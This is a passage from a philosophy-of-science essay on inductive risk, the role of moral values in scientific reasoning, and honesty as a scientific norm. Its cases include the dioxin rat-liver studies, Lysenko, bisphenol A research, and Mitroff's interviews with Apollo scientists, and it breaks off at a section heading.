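The American philosopher Isaac Levi rejected both Rudner's conclusion and Jeffrey's way of avoiding it. He thought that scientists do accept hypotheses and don't need moral judgements to do so. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, sets out the reply Levi published in 1960. A person can accept a hypothesis without any practical objective, so accepting it is not the same as acting on it. A hypothesis must reach some minimum probability to be accepted, but the investigator's own values need not determine that minimum. Once she has committed herself to her profession's canons of inference, she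 "need make no further value judgments".

Audi applies this to Rudner's drug example. A scientist may accept that the drug isn't toxic, intend to test it further, and still decline to support its general use. She decides as a scientist whether the hypothesis meets the standard for acceptance, and as a responsible person whether it is reasonable to give the drug to the public. In a life-or-death emergency she would presumably take it herself. Audi grants that adopting a standard of acceptance involves evaluation, but he thinks Rudner never showed that the evaluation must be moral.

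This account describes how a scientist makes up her own mind, but it applies less well to a published finding. A standard that treats drugs and belt buckles alike ignores the difference between a death and a loose belt, which matters when people rely on the result. Douglas notes that researchers usually take their significance level from the tradition of their field or from a computer package. She cites the philosopher Carl Cranor, who estimates that in regulating toxic substances the standard conventions produce too many false negatives, and that these cost society more than false positives do. If Cranor is right, the profession has made a poor moral choice. A toxicologist who follows the convention has let others make that choice for her.

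Some people would welcome a public standard because it is fairer than leaving the choice to each researcher's conscience. It also fits the constraint view, since the moral judgement then comes from outside the inquiry. But this works only if the standard leaves nothing important for the individual scientist to decide.

The philosopher Ernan McMullin argued that the consequences of error are the responsibility of whoever applies the science. Douglas objects that scientists can foresee these consequences because people treat what they affirm as authoritative, and that we blame others who ignore foreseeable harm, such as reckless drivers. In her later chapter, she allows two possible grounds for exempting scientists. The first is that the search for truth outranks every other good, but societies evidently don't believe this, since they limit experiments on people and cancel expensive projects.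 The second is that somebody else could weigh the consequences for them. Her study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, is meant to show why that is difficult.

### The rat livers

In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the first long-term study of whether dioxin causes cancer. They fed rats one of three daily doses for two years, close to a natural lifespan, and then examined their organs. The tumours that received most attention were in the livers of the females. Regulators relied heavily on the study, and pathologists later went back to the same slides. Robert Squire re-read them in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1990 a panel of seven pathologists read them again at the request of the paper industry. Douglas gives the number of female rats in which each reading found liver tumours:

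| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) | 1978, Dow | 1980, Squire | 1990, panel of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

All three readings show a significant increase in tumours at the two higher doses, but the size of the increase differs. At the middle dose, the tumour rate was about 30 percentage points above that of the undosed rats in the 1978 reading, and about 16 points above in the 1990 reading.

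Part of the reason is that pathologists adopted a new system in the mid-1980s for classifying growths in the rat liver. The seven pathologists who reviewed the slides in 1990 still disagreed and had to vote, and they called four votes out of seven a consensus. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules based on their count.

Douglas asks what a pathologist should do with a borderline growth. If she counts all such growths as harmless, she will make few false positives but probably several false negatives, so dioxin will look safer than it is and the public's health may suffer. If she counts them all as cancers, dioxin will look more dangerous than it is, and industry may pay for needless regulation. Since either policy favours one kind of mistake, Douglas concludes that the pathologist ought to consider which kind would be worse.

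The obvious remedy is blinding, which means hiding from the pathologists which rats received which dose. If they then lean one way on borderline growths, they will lean the same way for dosed and undosed rats, and the difference between the groups will stay roughly the same. Douglas approves of blinding but thinks it couldn't fully work here. The livers of rats given the two higher doses showed signs of poisoning that any pathologist would recognise, and most of the borderline growths were in those livers.

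The case shows that competent people could read the same slides differently, and that the difference had consequences they could foresee. It doesn't show that any pathologist thought about regulation while reading them, or that the paper industry's interests lowered the count. Dow's toxicologists, though employed by a chemical company, found more than twice as many tumours at the middle dose as the 1990 panel did.

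It is less clear that a pathologist in this position should lean towards the safer mistake. If she counts doubtful growths as cancers to protect the public, and a regulator who doesn't know this adds a safety margin for the same reason, they will have allowed for the same danger twice. She might do better to report two totals, one with the doubtful growths and one without.

### From high doses to low ones

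Regulators also had to estimate what dioxin does at doses far lower than those the rats received. Toxicologists use two models for this. Under the threshold model, a chemical has no effect below a certain dose. Under the linear model, the risk shrinks with the dose but disappears only at zero, so toxicologists draw a straight line from the lowest informative results down to the origin.

The threshold model goes back to the old maxim that the dose makes the poison. The linear model comes from research on radiation, where a single particle can damage a cell's DNA and, very rarely, start a cancer. Dioxin doesn't fit either model neatly, because it seems not to damage DNA and instead promotes the growth of cells that are already cancerous.

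The rats at the lowest dose had no more tumours than the undosed rats in any of the three readings, which looks like a threshold. Defenders of the threshold model can also point out that in the 1990 reading, eight of the nine livers with tumours at the middle dose and all 18 at the highest dose showed signs of poisoning. The livers with tumours in the other two groups showed no signs of poisoning. Perhaps dioxin killed liver cells, the liver replaced them quickly, and the rapid growth led to cancer. If so, a dose too small to poison the liver would not cause liver tumours.

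Critics answer that dioxin promotes tumours in other organs too, so the poisoning may accompany the cancer without causing it. They also doubt that an experiment with 50 rats could detect a small effect. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, the experiment would almost certainly miss it, but the same rate among a million people would mean 10,000 extra cases.

The acceptable dose depends heavily on the model. US regulators aimed for a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in a million. By rough arithmetic, a straight line from the middle dose to zero reaches that risk at a dose between 16,000 and 35,000 times smaller than the lowest dose in the experiment, depending on the reading of the slides. The same line predicts only one or two extra tumours among the 50 rats at the lowest dose, too few to tell from chance. So the data are compatible with both a straight line,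 which implies that the lowest dose is far too dangerous, and a threshold, which implies that it is harmless. Countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries such as the United States, which did not.

Douglas thinks scientists who choose between the models must weigh the harm of being wrong in each direction. Evidence about how dioxin works could still settle the choice, so her argument doesn't make it arbitrary. Her argument also doesn't allow anyone to infer that there is no threshold because a threshold would be bad for public health, which would be wishful thinking. She claims only that while the evidence rules out neither model, someone who adopts one for a regulator's use is deciding which mistake to risk.

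### Hedging and handing over

Betz would have the toxicologists report the evidence and leave that decision to the government. If a firm claim might be wrong, scientists can hedge it until there is practically no risk of error. In *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, Elliott gives the example of claiming only that a particular set of data provides evidence that a chemical "might possibly be carcinogenic".

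Elliott also reports that Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown argue it is unrealistic to expect scientists to hand over every choice that affects the risk of error. In the dioxin study, somebody had to choose the doses, the number of rats, the system for classifying growths, the significance level and the model for low doses, and then judge the doubtful livers one by one. Even ten such choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations. No minister could choose among them sensibly, and one who tried would still need a toxicologist to explain the options.

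Hedging has a drawback too, since a very guarded claim may be useless to anyone who has to set a limit. Elliott thinks that deciding how far to hedge is a value judgement. Menon and Stegenga would reply that this judgement is a limit on the inquiry and not a step in the inference. That may be true of hedges researchers agree on in advance, but a pathologist usually finds out which growths are doubtful only when she sees them.

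Betz's proposal can still help a great deal, because some choices matter more than others. In the rough calculation for dioxin, switching from one reading of the slides to another changes the acceptable dose by a factor of about two, whereas national limits differed by a factor of about 100 depending on the model. Toxicologists can read the slides themselves, report the results of both models and let the government choose between them. Scientists would still make many small value judgements, but officials whom voters can remove would make the one that affects people most.

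### Does it matter for objectivity?

One can accept Rudner's conclusion and still deny that it harms the objectivity of science. On this view, moral values can only strengthen scientific standards. Fear of a terrible mistake can make scientists demand more evidence than usual, as it does for Rudner's drug, but they never accept a shaky hypothesis just to avoid missing its benefits. A doctor who prescribes an unproven treatment to a desperate patient knows that she has gone beyond the science.

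This is true of the drug but not in general. The formula lowers the standard of evidence whenever a false rejection would be worse than a false acceptance, as in the emergency room. A pathologist who, to protect the public, counts every doubtful growth as a tumour accepts that dioxin causes cancer on less evidence than a colleague who doesn't. If the emergency doctor is only taking a precaution and hasn't accepted anything, the same is true of the scientist who holds back the drug, and her case no longer shows that values raise the standard for acceptance.

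A better reason to think that objectivity can survive is that moving the bar for accepting a hypothesis doesn't change how probable the evidence makes the hypothesis, so a reader who knows where the bar was can correct for that. The harm comes when scientists don't say where they set the bar, because two honest laboratories may then announce opposite conclusions from the same data without anyone else knowing why. Rudner thought that scientists should pursue objectivity by becoming precise about the value judgements they make, instead of making them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly".

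### Other arguments, and how far this one reaches

Elliott lists six arguments against the value-free ideal, one of which is inductive risk. The gap argument is that data never fully establish the conclusions scientists draw from them, and that assumptions shaped by values fill the gap. Many anthropologists, for instance, assumed that hunting mattered more than gathering in human evolution, though the evidence didn't settle the question. Elliott notes that by itself this shows only that values influence science, not that they should. The conceptual argument is that some scientific terms contain value judgements, so nobody can test whether friendship increases well-being without a view of what it is to live well. The contingency argument is the broader claim that scientists constantly make choices that logic and evidence don't force on them, and are responsible for the foreseeable effects.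 The aims argument is that research often has practical goals besides truth. A regulator, for example, may need a quick, standardised test more than the most accurate one. Finally, the blurred boundaries argument is that the distinctions on which the ideal depends aren't clear-cut. For example, companies that fund only researchers whose methods suit them can skew a whole body of evidence without biasing anyone's reasoning. The conceptual and aims arguments don't depend on the risk of error, so they would still apply even if Jeffrey were right that scientists should only report probabilities.

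Rudner's argument applies to less of science than he thought. It fails for a scientist's private beliefs, which she can fit to the evidence without asking what would happen if she were wrong. In fields like the study of atom beams, it shows at most that scientists weigh one kind of scientific loss against another. Some research, like Bohr's, turns out to have enormous consequences that nobody could have predicted, and it would be unreasonable to ask scientists to weigh those in advance.

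The argument holds where the evidence is uncertain, the consequences of a mistake are foreseeable, and other people will rely on what the scientist reports. Much of toxicology, drug testing and scientific advice to governments meets these conditions, though professional standards and careful reporting can relieve individual scientists of many of the moral judgements. In these fields, a defender of the constraint view can still maintain that moral values don't affect how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis, but not that the evidence alone determines when a scientist should announce that a drug is safe.

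## If values enter science, what stops them from corrupting it?

Anyone who lets moral values into scientific reasoning has to explain how to keep harmful influences out. Critics usually point to Soviet genetics and industry-funded research, which values damaged in different ways.

### Soviet genetics and insensitive rats

Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who became famous in the late 1920s for chilling moist seed so that farmers could sow winter wheat in spring. He claimed that plants could pass the effects on to their offspring, and he rejected the genetics based on Gregor Mendel's work. His promises of quick harvests pleased a government short of food, and his theory suited the Communist Party, which expected a new environment to produce new kinds of living things. The secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in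 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told the Academy of Agricultural Sciences that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had edited. Universities stopped teaching Mendelian genetics, and many biologists lost their posts. Lysenko kept his influence until the mid-1960s.

Popular accounts often also blame Lysenko for mass deaths. IAI's *Bias in science can and must be exposed*, for example, attributes millions of deaths to his agricultural policies. This is hard to support for the Soviet Union. The great famine there came in 1932 and 1933, before he ran the Academy, and its main causes were forced collectivisation and the state's seizure of grain. Chinese officials used some of his methods in the late 1950s, which may have worsened the famine there, but grain seizures were a major cause of that famine too.

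Soviet officials treated agreement with party doctrine as a reason to believe Lysenko's theory of heredity, and they punished the people who could have shown that it was false. Scientists often believe things for bad reasons, but other scientists usually expose those reasons. Lysenko's theory lasted because the state had silenced his critics.

Values can also distort research without police coercion. Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical found in plastic bottles and the linings of food cans, can interfere with hormones. Sikorski, who takes the case from the philosopher Torsten Wilholt, reports that industry-funded toxicologists tended to test BPA on a strain of rat that is less sensitive to it. None of the industry-funded studies found harm, while about 90% of the government-funded ones did. The choice of rat may not explain the whole gap, but it could help produce a reassuring result without anyone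 fabricating data.

### The new demarcation problem

*The new demarcation problem* (Holman and Wilholt, 2022) argues that philosophers should stop debating whether values belong in science and work out which influences are legitimate. The name refers to the older problem of telling science from pseudoscience, which Karl Popper made famous. Popper's answer was that a theory is scientific if observation could refute it. That criterion doesn't help with BPA, because the claim that it is harmless is testable and the toxicologists did test it. *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem* (Resnik and Elliott, 2023) asks how we can consistently let a university toxicologist's concern for public health affect how she interprets her data but forbid a company toxicologist to design a study that favours profits.

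Some philosophers hold that values are legitimate in science when they are the right ones, but people disagree about which values are right, and even good values, such as a concern for health rather than profit, can lead scientists astray. Lysenko promised to feed people. Sikorski cites Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos promised to run many medical tests on a tiny amount of blood. She urged her scientists to dismiss results that counted against the method as outliers. A court convicted her of defrauding investors, though most of the jurors believed that she had sincerely wanted to improve medicine.

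### Douglas's rule

In her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Heather Douglas proposed judging values by the role they play. A value plays a direct role when it is a reason to accept a claim, and an indirect role when it affects only how much evidence a scientist requires, as in the argument from inductive risk. Douglas allows moral values a direct role when scientists choose a topic or rule out a cruel experiment, but only an indirect one when they assess a hypothesis.

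Suppose the evidence makes it 0.97 probable that a chemical in food packaging is harmless. One toxicologist thinks clearing a poison would be 99 times as bad as banning a harmless chemical, so she won't call the chemical harmless unless that probability exceeds 0.99. Her colleague, who has campaigned against plastic for years, also declines to call it harmless, but because he wants a ban. Then new experiments raise the probability to 0.995. She now has to accept that the chemical is harmless, while he has no reason to change his mind, because he still wants the ban. Her value played an indirect role, by setting how much evidence she needed, while his played a direct role, by deciding the verdict. Lysenko's patrons were in the colleague's position, because they rejected Mendel's theory for conflicting with party doctrine, and no harvest could remove that conflict.

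Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, found that Douglas had drawn the line between these roles in several ways that don't quite match. Sometimes she contrasts the direct consequences of a choice with the consequences of error. But if scientists wrongly declare a pesticide safe and more people get cancer, those cancers are both a consequence of error and a fairly direct consequence of the announcement. Elsewhere she contrasts intended consequences with unintended ones. One repair Elliott suggests is to say that a value plays an indirect role only when it concerns what would happen if the scientist were wrong, a test the toxicologist passes and her colleague fails.

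The rule is more useful to an honest scientist than to someone trying to catch a dishonest one. While the probability stood at 0.97, the two refusals would have looked the same to an outsider. Elliott thinks the distinction may belong in an ideal of good science but does little to regulate how values influence research, especially across a whole community.

A scientist can also demand so much evidence that almost nothing would satisfy him. Sikorski recalls a trial in which the medical expert Martin Cline was asked whether smoking three packs a day for twenty years might have contributed to a person's lung cancer. Cline answered that one could not say so "with certainty". The tobacco industry had given him $300,000 a year for ten years, which he called a gift. Douglas could reply that a standard this high needs defending. By the earlier arithmetic, it implies that wrongly blaming cigarettes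 is vastly worse than wrongly clearing them, and hardly anyone would say so openly. Her rule therefore works much better if scientists have to state their standards of evidence.

Resnik and Elliott also object that values can bias research long before anyone weighs the evidence. A company toxicologist may decide not to measure a chemical's effect on hormones because he doesn't want to find one. He never treats profit as evidence, and he may correctly interpret the data he does collect. The philosopher Daniel Steel's stricter rule lets moral values decide only between options that are equally good on epistemic grounds. It has the same problem, because two study designs can be equally rigorous even if only one looks for the harm.

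They also describe a case in which the rule may be too strict. Suppose several climate models fit the data equally well. One could argue that scientists should recommend the models with mid-range estimates, because the lowest estimates won't convince the public that the problem is serious and the highest may sound alarmist. This is a poor reason to relax the rule, because a government planning sea walls needs to know how bad things might get, and the scientists could report the whole range.

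The choice of value-laden concepts such as well-being is a better candidate for an exception, since a moral value seems to play a direct role in defining them. In *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science*, Lewens offers a way to reconcile this with Douglas's view. Values may help scientists choose a definition, and the scientists then test a purely factual claim. He points out that this works only if choosing definitions isn't itself part of the inner work of science.

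### Do values make results harder to repeat?

Sikorski thinks that Douglas's rule permits some of the practices behind the replication crisis. He imagines two scientists who test whether a new medical product has harmful side effects and get identical, inconclusive data. One grew up in a town with high unemployment and hopes the product will bring jobs, so she demands strong evidence of harm and concludes that the product is safe. The other comes from a family with a history of serious illness, demands less evidence and concludes that it is dangerous. Both obey the rule. But if the second study was meant to check the first, the check has failed because of the scientists' personal histories.

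He connects this with a large project by the Open Science Collaboration, which repeated 100 experiments from leading psychology journals. Only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result. He also cites research on whether left-handedness is associated with disorders such as dyslexia. Researchers had linked dyslexia to mixed-handedness, strong left-handedness and strong right-handedness. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop showed by simulation that a researcher who can define handedness after seeing the data is almost guaranteed to find a statistically significant link. If there is no real effect and a researcher tries ten independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%.

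Defenders of Douglas can reply that the two imagined scientists report the same findings and differ only in their verdicts, as anyone who reads both reports will see. In the psychology project, the findings themselves changed. Fewer than half of the original effect sizes fell within the margin of error of the repeat. Different methods can explain that, as with the rats, but different standards of evidence can't. Sikorski's argument is therefore stronger against values that affect the design of a study than against values that determine how much evidence is needed to accept its result.

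They can also deny that the rule permits the worst practices. In optional stopping, a researcher keeps adding participants until the hoped-for correlation appears and then stops. Sikorski thinks this could count as deciding how much evidence is enough. But a researcher who does this and reports a 5 per cent significance level understates the risk of a false positive without weighing the harm it would do. Wanting a publishable result also isn't a judgment about what would happen if the result were false.

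Sikorski recommends that scientists follow their field's conventions, state any further assumptions openly, and register their plans before they collect data. He also favours multiverse analysis, which means running the analysis under many or all reasonable choices and reporting every outcome. He presents these as steps towards the value-free ideal, but people who reject that ideal can adopt them too. For example, a toxicologist could set a demanding standard for moral reasons and register it before collecting data.

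It is less clear that the conventions themselves are free of moral values. Sikorski argues that scientists justify them on epistemic grounds, and that where those grounds don't settle the choice, it is arbitrary, like driving on the left. That seems right about the choice between 80 and 81 per cent power. But a study with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent significance level has a 20 per cent chance of missing a real effect of the expected size, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect when there is none. Someone testing for poisons might want those figures reversed, for the reason Cranor gave.

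### Declaring the values

Scientists can at least declare their value judgements, as Rudner wanted, so that readers can correct for them. But readers can't correct for missing evidence. A reader who learns that a company chose insensitive rats will trust the study less but still won't know what BPA does to sensitive rats. Full disclosure is also impractical, for the same reason a minister couldn't settle every choice in the dioxin study.

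Critics also worry that scientists who admit to having values will lose the public's trust. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Values in environmental research* with 494 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read about a fictional scientist and saw the last slide of the scientist's talk, which stated either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. Some versions also stated that economic growth, or public health, should be a national priority. Participants then rated their trust in the scientist from 1 to 7. Declaring a concern for economic growth lowered trust by 0.89 points, and declaring a concern for public health lowered it by 0.46. In a second experiment with 482 people, the scientist recommended a policy instead, and only the concern for growth clearly reduced trust.

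In the first experiment, the scientist usually lost no trust when the conclusion went against the declared value, as when one who favoured public health found that BPA was harmless. The exception was that a scientist who favoured growth and found harm lost 0.67 points among participants who put public health first. Participants seem to have used the declaration to look for bias, which is its purpose. Lower trust isn't always bad, since a jury ought to have trusted Martin Cline less once it heard about the money.

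Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the first experiment with 988 US adults and a standard questionnaire on the trustworthiness of experts. Declaring a value lowered the scientist's rating by only 0.12 points, which could easily be chance. The conclusion mattered far more, with participants rating the scientist who found harm about one point higher than the one who found none. They also rated the scientist about 0.6 points higher when the declared priority was public health than when it was economic growth. After Hicks and Lobato accounted for which priority the scientist declared, whether participants shared it made no clear difference.

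The two experiments are hard to reconcile. Hicks and Lobato still found the loss of trust when they applied their own statistical method to the older data, so the choice of method doesn't explain the difference. They suggest that during the COVID-19 pandemic people may have grown used to hearing scientists talk about protecting health. Their sample contained more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, and BPA is a much less heated subject than climate change or vaccines.

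Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald (2024), in *Consistent effects of science and scientist characteristics on public trust*, studied outspokenness instead of disclosure. They showed 8,441 people in ten countries, including China, Brazil, Turkey and the United States, short invented news items about scientific findings. Some items described the scientist as speaking out on the issue in public and on social media. Speaking out slightly raised the scientist's rating for honesty and made no difference to ratings of competence or of the research's trustworthiness, although the researchers had expected it to reduce trust.

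| Experiment | Participants | What the scientist did | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott and colleagues, first experiment | 494, US | Declared a priority while reporting on BPA | −0.89 (growth), −0.46 (health), on a 7-point scale |
| Elliott and colleagues, second experiment | 482, US | Declared a priority while recommending a policy | −1.05 (growth), −0.27 (health, may be chance), on a 7-point scale |
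| Hicks and Lobato | 988, US | Declared a priority while reporting on BPA | −0.12 (may be chance), on a 7-point scale |
| Younger-Khan and colleagues | 8,441, ten countries | Spoke out publicly on the issue | +0.028 for honesty, on a 4-point scale |

Du Bois expected people to reject research by scientists who wanted anything besides the truth. The newer experiments give that fear little support, at least on subjects that don't divide the public. Hicks, Lobato and colleagues, in *Developing Measures of Public Perceptions of Values in Science*, also found that Americans who believe in the value-free ideal trust science neither more nor less than those who don't. These findings don't show that scientists can be open about their values without losing trust on a subject like climate change, where people already take sides.

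### Using the public's values

Another proposal is that scientists should use democratically endorsed values instead of their own. Toxicologists, for example, would follow a parliament's instructions about how cautious to be. This answers the main worry behind the democratic argument for value freedom.

But it is often unclear what the public has endorsed. Votes are rare, polls are crude, and the population may be evenly divided. The philosopher Philip Kitcher appeals instead to an ideal discussion, in which well-informed representatives of everyone affected learn about the science and about one another's needs. *Beyond Value Sovereignty* (Silva 2022), drawing on the philosopher Larroulet Philippi, objects that nobody knows what such a discussion would conclude. Without knowing that, a toxicologist can't use the discussion to check her choice.

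*Managing Values in Science* (2026), a paper from Virginia Tech, argues that even if scientists knew the public's values, systematically following them would have a serious drawback, because science would become less able to help the public revise and improve those values. In Du Bois's America, for example, most white voters accepted racial inequality. If historians had settled doubtful questions by those voters' values, their findings would have made inequality look reasonable, and the voters would have had less reason to change their minds. The paper instead proposes Systematic Value Pluralism, which it presents as a better way to secure legitimacy and trust while keeping science able to criticise. Going by the name, scientists would presumably work with several sets of values at once. They might, for example, report what the BPA evidence implies for people who most fear poisoning and for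 people who most fear needless bans.

Sikorski argues that if all scientists shared the same values, their results would replicate well even when biased, because everyone would lean the same way. The bias would then affect all research and be much harder to notice, since failed replications are one way scientists discover hidden assumptions.

### Relying on critics

Helen Longino argues that objectivity depends on how a scientific community handles criticism, not on ridding each scientist of values. Her 1990 book *Science as Social Knowledge* gives four conditions. A community must have recognised places to publish criticism, respond to that criticism, share some standards for judging it, and treat its members as intellectual equals, with some allowance for differences in expertise. Where these conditions hold, people with different values will notice each other's assumptions. The historian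 Naomi Oreskes, writing in Scientific American, similarly credits science's objectivity to peer review and diversity, not to scientists "patrolling their own biases".

Longino's account explains the Lysenko affair better than Douglas's rule does. Douglas can show that the party had a bad reason for its belief, but Longino can also explain that the belief lasted because the state closed the places where critics could publish and gave Lysenko an authority that his arguments didn't justify.

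Longino's account does less well with BPA. Industry-funded toxicologists published their studies and others criticised them, so the system worked, but slowly. Resnik and Elliott ask what happens if a company can afford ten studies that show its product is safe and the government can afford only one that shows it isn't. The company may win the argument by sheer numbers. Silva, following the philosopher Manuela Fernández Pinto, adds that Longino's account assumes science is conducted in public, but much research is now private and commercial. Critics can't examine trials they don't know about. Longino could answer that such a community fails her conditions and so doesn't count as objective. That answer is consistent but leaves open how a regulator should treat the ten studies.

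### Norms and case law

Resnik and Elliott doubt that any single test can separate good influences from bad. They propose eighteen norms, including honesty, rigour, openness, care for research subjects and social responsibility. Some of these serve knowledge directly, some help scientists work together, and some make science accountable to the public. A study can meet them to different degrees. A judge deciding whether to admit a study as evidence would ask whether it had proper controls, whether the sample was large enough and who paid for it. By these standards the industry-funded BPA studies do badly on rigour, whatever the toxicologists' motives were.

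Resnik and Elliott call such norms platitudes unless rules and procedures back them up. Silva objects more broadly that the more cases criteria for legitimate values are meant to cover, the less they help with any particular one. Resnik and Elliott largely avoid this problem by letting the weight of each norm vary with the context, but as a result two fair-minded people may apply the list to the same study and disagree.

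Detailed rules about methods can prevent much of the corruption. In 2001 the US National Toxicology Program published a recommendation that researchers choose test animals for their responsiveness, "not on convenience and familiarity". The animals should react to a substance already known to have the effect in question, because otherwise a finding of no harm means little. This rule would disqualify the insensitive rats without anyone having to prove what the researchers wanted. But according to Sikorski, cases of this kind inspired the rule, so it came too late for those studies.

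Law often develops in the same way, with judges working out rules as they settle particular disputes. Scarffe and Valde (2025), in *Toward a Jurisprudential Philosophy of Science*, compare the value-free ideal in science with a similar ideal in law and reject both. They suggest that philosophers of science could learn more from legal theory than from moral and political philosophy. The comparison has some appeal because people allow judges to have values when a statute doesn't settle a case, but still expect them to be impartial, give their reasons and accept that a higher court may overturn them. A toxicologist choosing a standard of evidence could work under similar expectations.

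The comparison with courts fails because an official ruling can't settle a scientific question. A court's final ruling settles a dispute even if the judges were mistaken, because somebody has to win. Soviet officials tried to settle a question about heredity this way in August 1948, but their ruling didn't change how plants inherit traits.

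## Is honesty a moral rule for scientists or part of the scientific method?

Critics can expose a bad argument, but they usually have to take the data on trust. The pathologists who re-examined Dow's slides could judge the growths in the rats' livers for themselves, but they had only Dow's word that each rat had eaten the stated dose for two years. If toxicologists often lied about doses, nobody could learn much from their slides. Several writers have concluded that scientific knowledge depends on honesty, and that at least one moral norm is therefore part of science itself.

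### What lying does to evidence

Suppose a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, and researchers test it with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level. A positive result is then 16 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so it raises the hypothesis's probability from 0.5 to 16/17, or about 0.94.

Now suppose that some researchers invent results, always positive ones, and that readers know how common this is but can't tell which papers are fake. If f is the share of results that are invented, readers will see a positive result with probability f + 0.8(1 − f) when the hypothesis is true and f + 0.05(1 − f) when it is false. If one result in ten is invented, these probabilities are 0.82 and 0.145, so a positive result is less than six times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false.

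| Share of results that are inventions | Probability after one positive result | Positive results in a row needed to pass 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 2 |
| One in ten | 0.85 | 3 |
| Half | 0.63 | 9 |
| All | 0.50 | No number is enough |

Scientists who lie also make their honest colleagues' work less valuable, because readers have to trust every paper less. A community with some liars can still learn, but more slowly and at greater expense. How much honesty it needs also depends on how hard its results are to check. If a computer has checked every line of a mathematician's proof, readers don't have to trust her. But they had to trust the doctors' notes from the fialuridine trial, because it killed patients and nobody could have repeated it just to check them.

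### Bronowski and Merton

The mathematician Jacob Bronowski (1958) drew a moral conclusion from this dependence on other people. In *Science and Human Values*, he argued that people build knowledge together, so anyone who wants to know things must be able to rely on what others say. He concluded that we ought to act so that "what IS true can be verified to be so". He was answering philosophers who held that a statement has meaning only if someone can test it, and who wrote as if each person could do the testing alone. He thought the findings of science were ethically neutral but the activity was not, which is close to Agazzi's distinction between science as knowledge and science as activity.

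Bronowski's argument fits Poincaré's pattern, which starts from an imperative. It holds that we should seek knowledge, that nobody can get it unless others tell the truth, and that we should therefore tell the truth. Read this way, the argument is valid, but it gives someone who doesn't care about knowledge no reason to be honest.

Bronowski wanted to derive much more than honesty from the pursuit of truth. He thought a society that explores the truth must encourage its members to be independent and to tolerate one another, and from this he drew dissent, free speech, justice, honour, human dignity and self-respect. His argument is stronger for dissent than for justice. Scientists probably need to be free to contradict each other to find their mistakes, but it is much less obvious that they need justice for people who aren't scientists.

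Merton had described the morals of science sixteen years earlier, as a sociologist studying what scientists expect of one another. He named four norms:

- Universalism, besides requiring impersonal tests of every claim, requires that scientific careers be open to anyone with the talent. When the Royal Society wanted to keep out John Graunt, a tradesman who had done pioneering work on population statistics, Charles II told it to admit him and any others like him.
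- "Communism", in Merton's quotation marks, means that findings belong to everyone. A discoverer gets recognition but may not keep the discovery secret, and for this reason people have thought less of Henry Cavendish, who left important work unpublished.
- Disinterestedness means that scientists answer to other scientists, who will punish them for putting their own advantage before the truth. Merton did not think it required pure motives.
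- Organised scepticism means suspending judgement until the evidence is in, and examining even beliefs that a church or state treats as sacred.

Honesty isn't on Merton's list of norms. He thought science had almost no fraud, which now looks optimistic, but he saw no evidence that scientists were better people than others. He credited the fact that fellow experts can check a scientist's results, so a cheat can expect to be caught. This is awkward for the argument from trust, which starts from the fact that most people can't check. The two are compatible if scientists check a few results and trust the rest, and if the risk of a check keeps most people honest. But then fear of being caught explains some of what Bronowski attributed to truthfulness.

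### The moon scientists

The sociologists and historians who came after Merton doubted that scientists followed his norms. The best-known challenge came from Ian Mitroff, who interviewed more than 40 scientists working on the Apollo lunar missions, four times each, as the rocks came back. Mitroff reports in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* that virtually all of them laughed at the idea of the dispassionate, unbiased observer. They also thought good scientists should be committed to their theories. They said that nobody gets through years of physical and bureaucratic obstacles without passion, that a question needs people to argue for each side, and that other scientists ignore neutral statements.

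In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), Mitroff proposed that scientists also follow the opposite of each of Merton's norms. They judge a claim partly by who makes it, keep work secret to avoid being beaten to a discovery, serve the interests of their own circle, and believe their own findings while doubting everyone else's. He argued that science needs both sets of norms. Secrecy shows why this is plausible. Researchers might have less reason to pursue a hunch for years if they had to share it at once, but nobody could use their findings if they never published.

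Mitroff's interviews supported honesty as a norm much more strongly than they supported disinterestedness. According to Mitroff, the scientists would do everything in their power to support their theories except cheat. One of them insisted on "a clear distinction between not being objective and cheating". But he also said that scientists give less weight to data that count against their views, and that reputable scientists do so without being aware of it. A scientist can therefore mislead readers without lying, by leaving things out.

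Later surveys found similar results. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* cites a study of British academics in which disinterestedness was the least popular of Merton's norms. In *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, small majorities of respondents supported the other three norms, but a sizeable majority thought personal beliefs and values should influence intellectual work at least sometimes.

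Scientists who support the norms also admit to fewer dubious practices. In *Why researchers cut corners*, Brooker (2026) asked 3,050 researchers about practices such as citing papers they hadn't read or presenting a surprise finding as if they had predicted it. Those more committed to universalism and organised scepticism reported fewer of these practices, with coefficients of −0.14 and −0.15. Researchers under more publication pressure reported more of them, with a coefficient of 0.12, so the norms seem to matter about as much as the pressure, though neither matters greatly. The link was weaker for communalism, the usual modern name for Merton's "communism", at −0.04.

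The respondents volunteered for the survey and reported on their own behaviour, and people who say they believe in the norms may be more reluctant to admit breaking them. Part of the association is also automatic, because some of the practices breach the norms by definition. Someone who omits papers that contradict her findings, for example, has already abandoned organised scepticism.

### Why shouldn't a scientist cheat?

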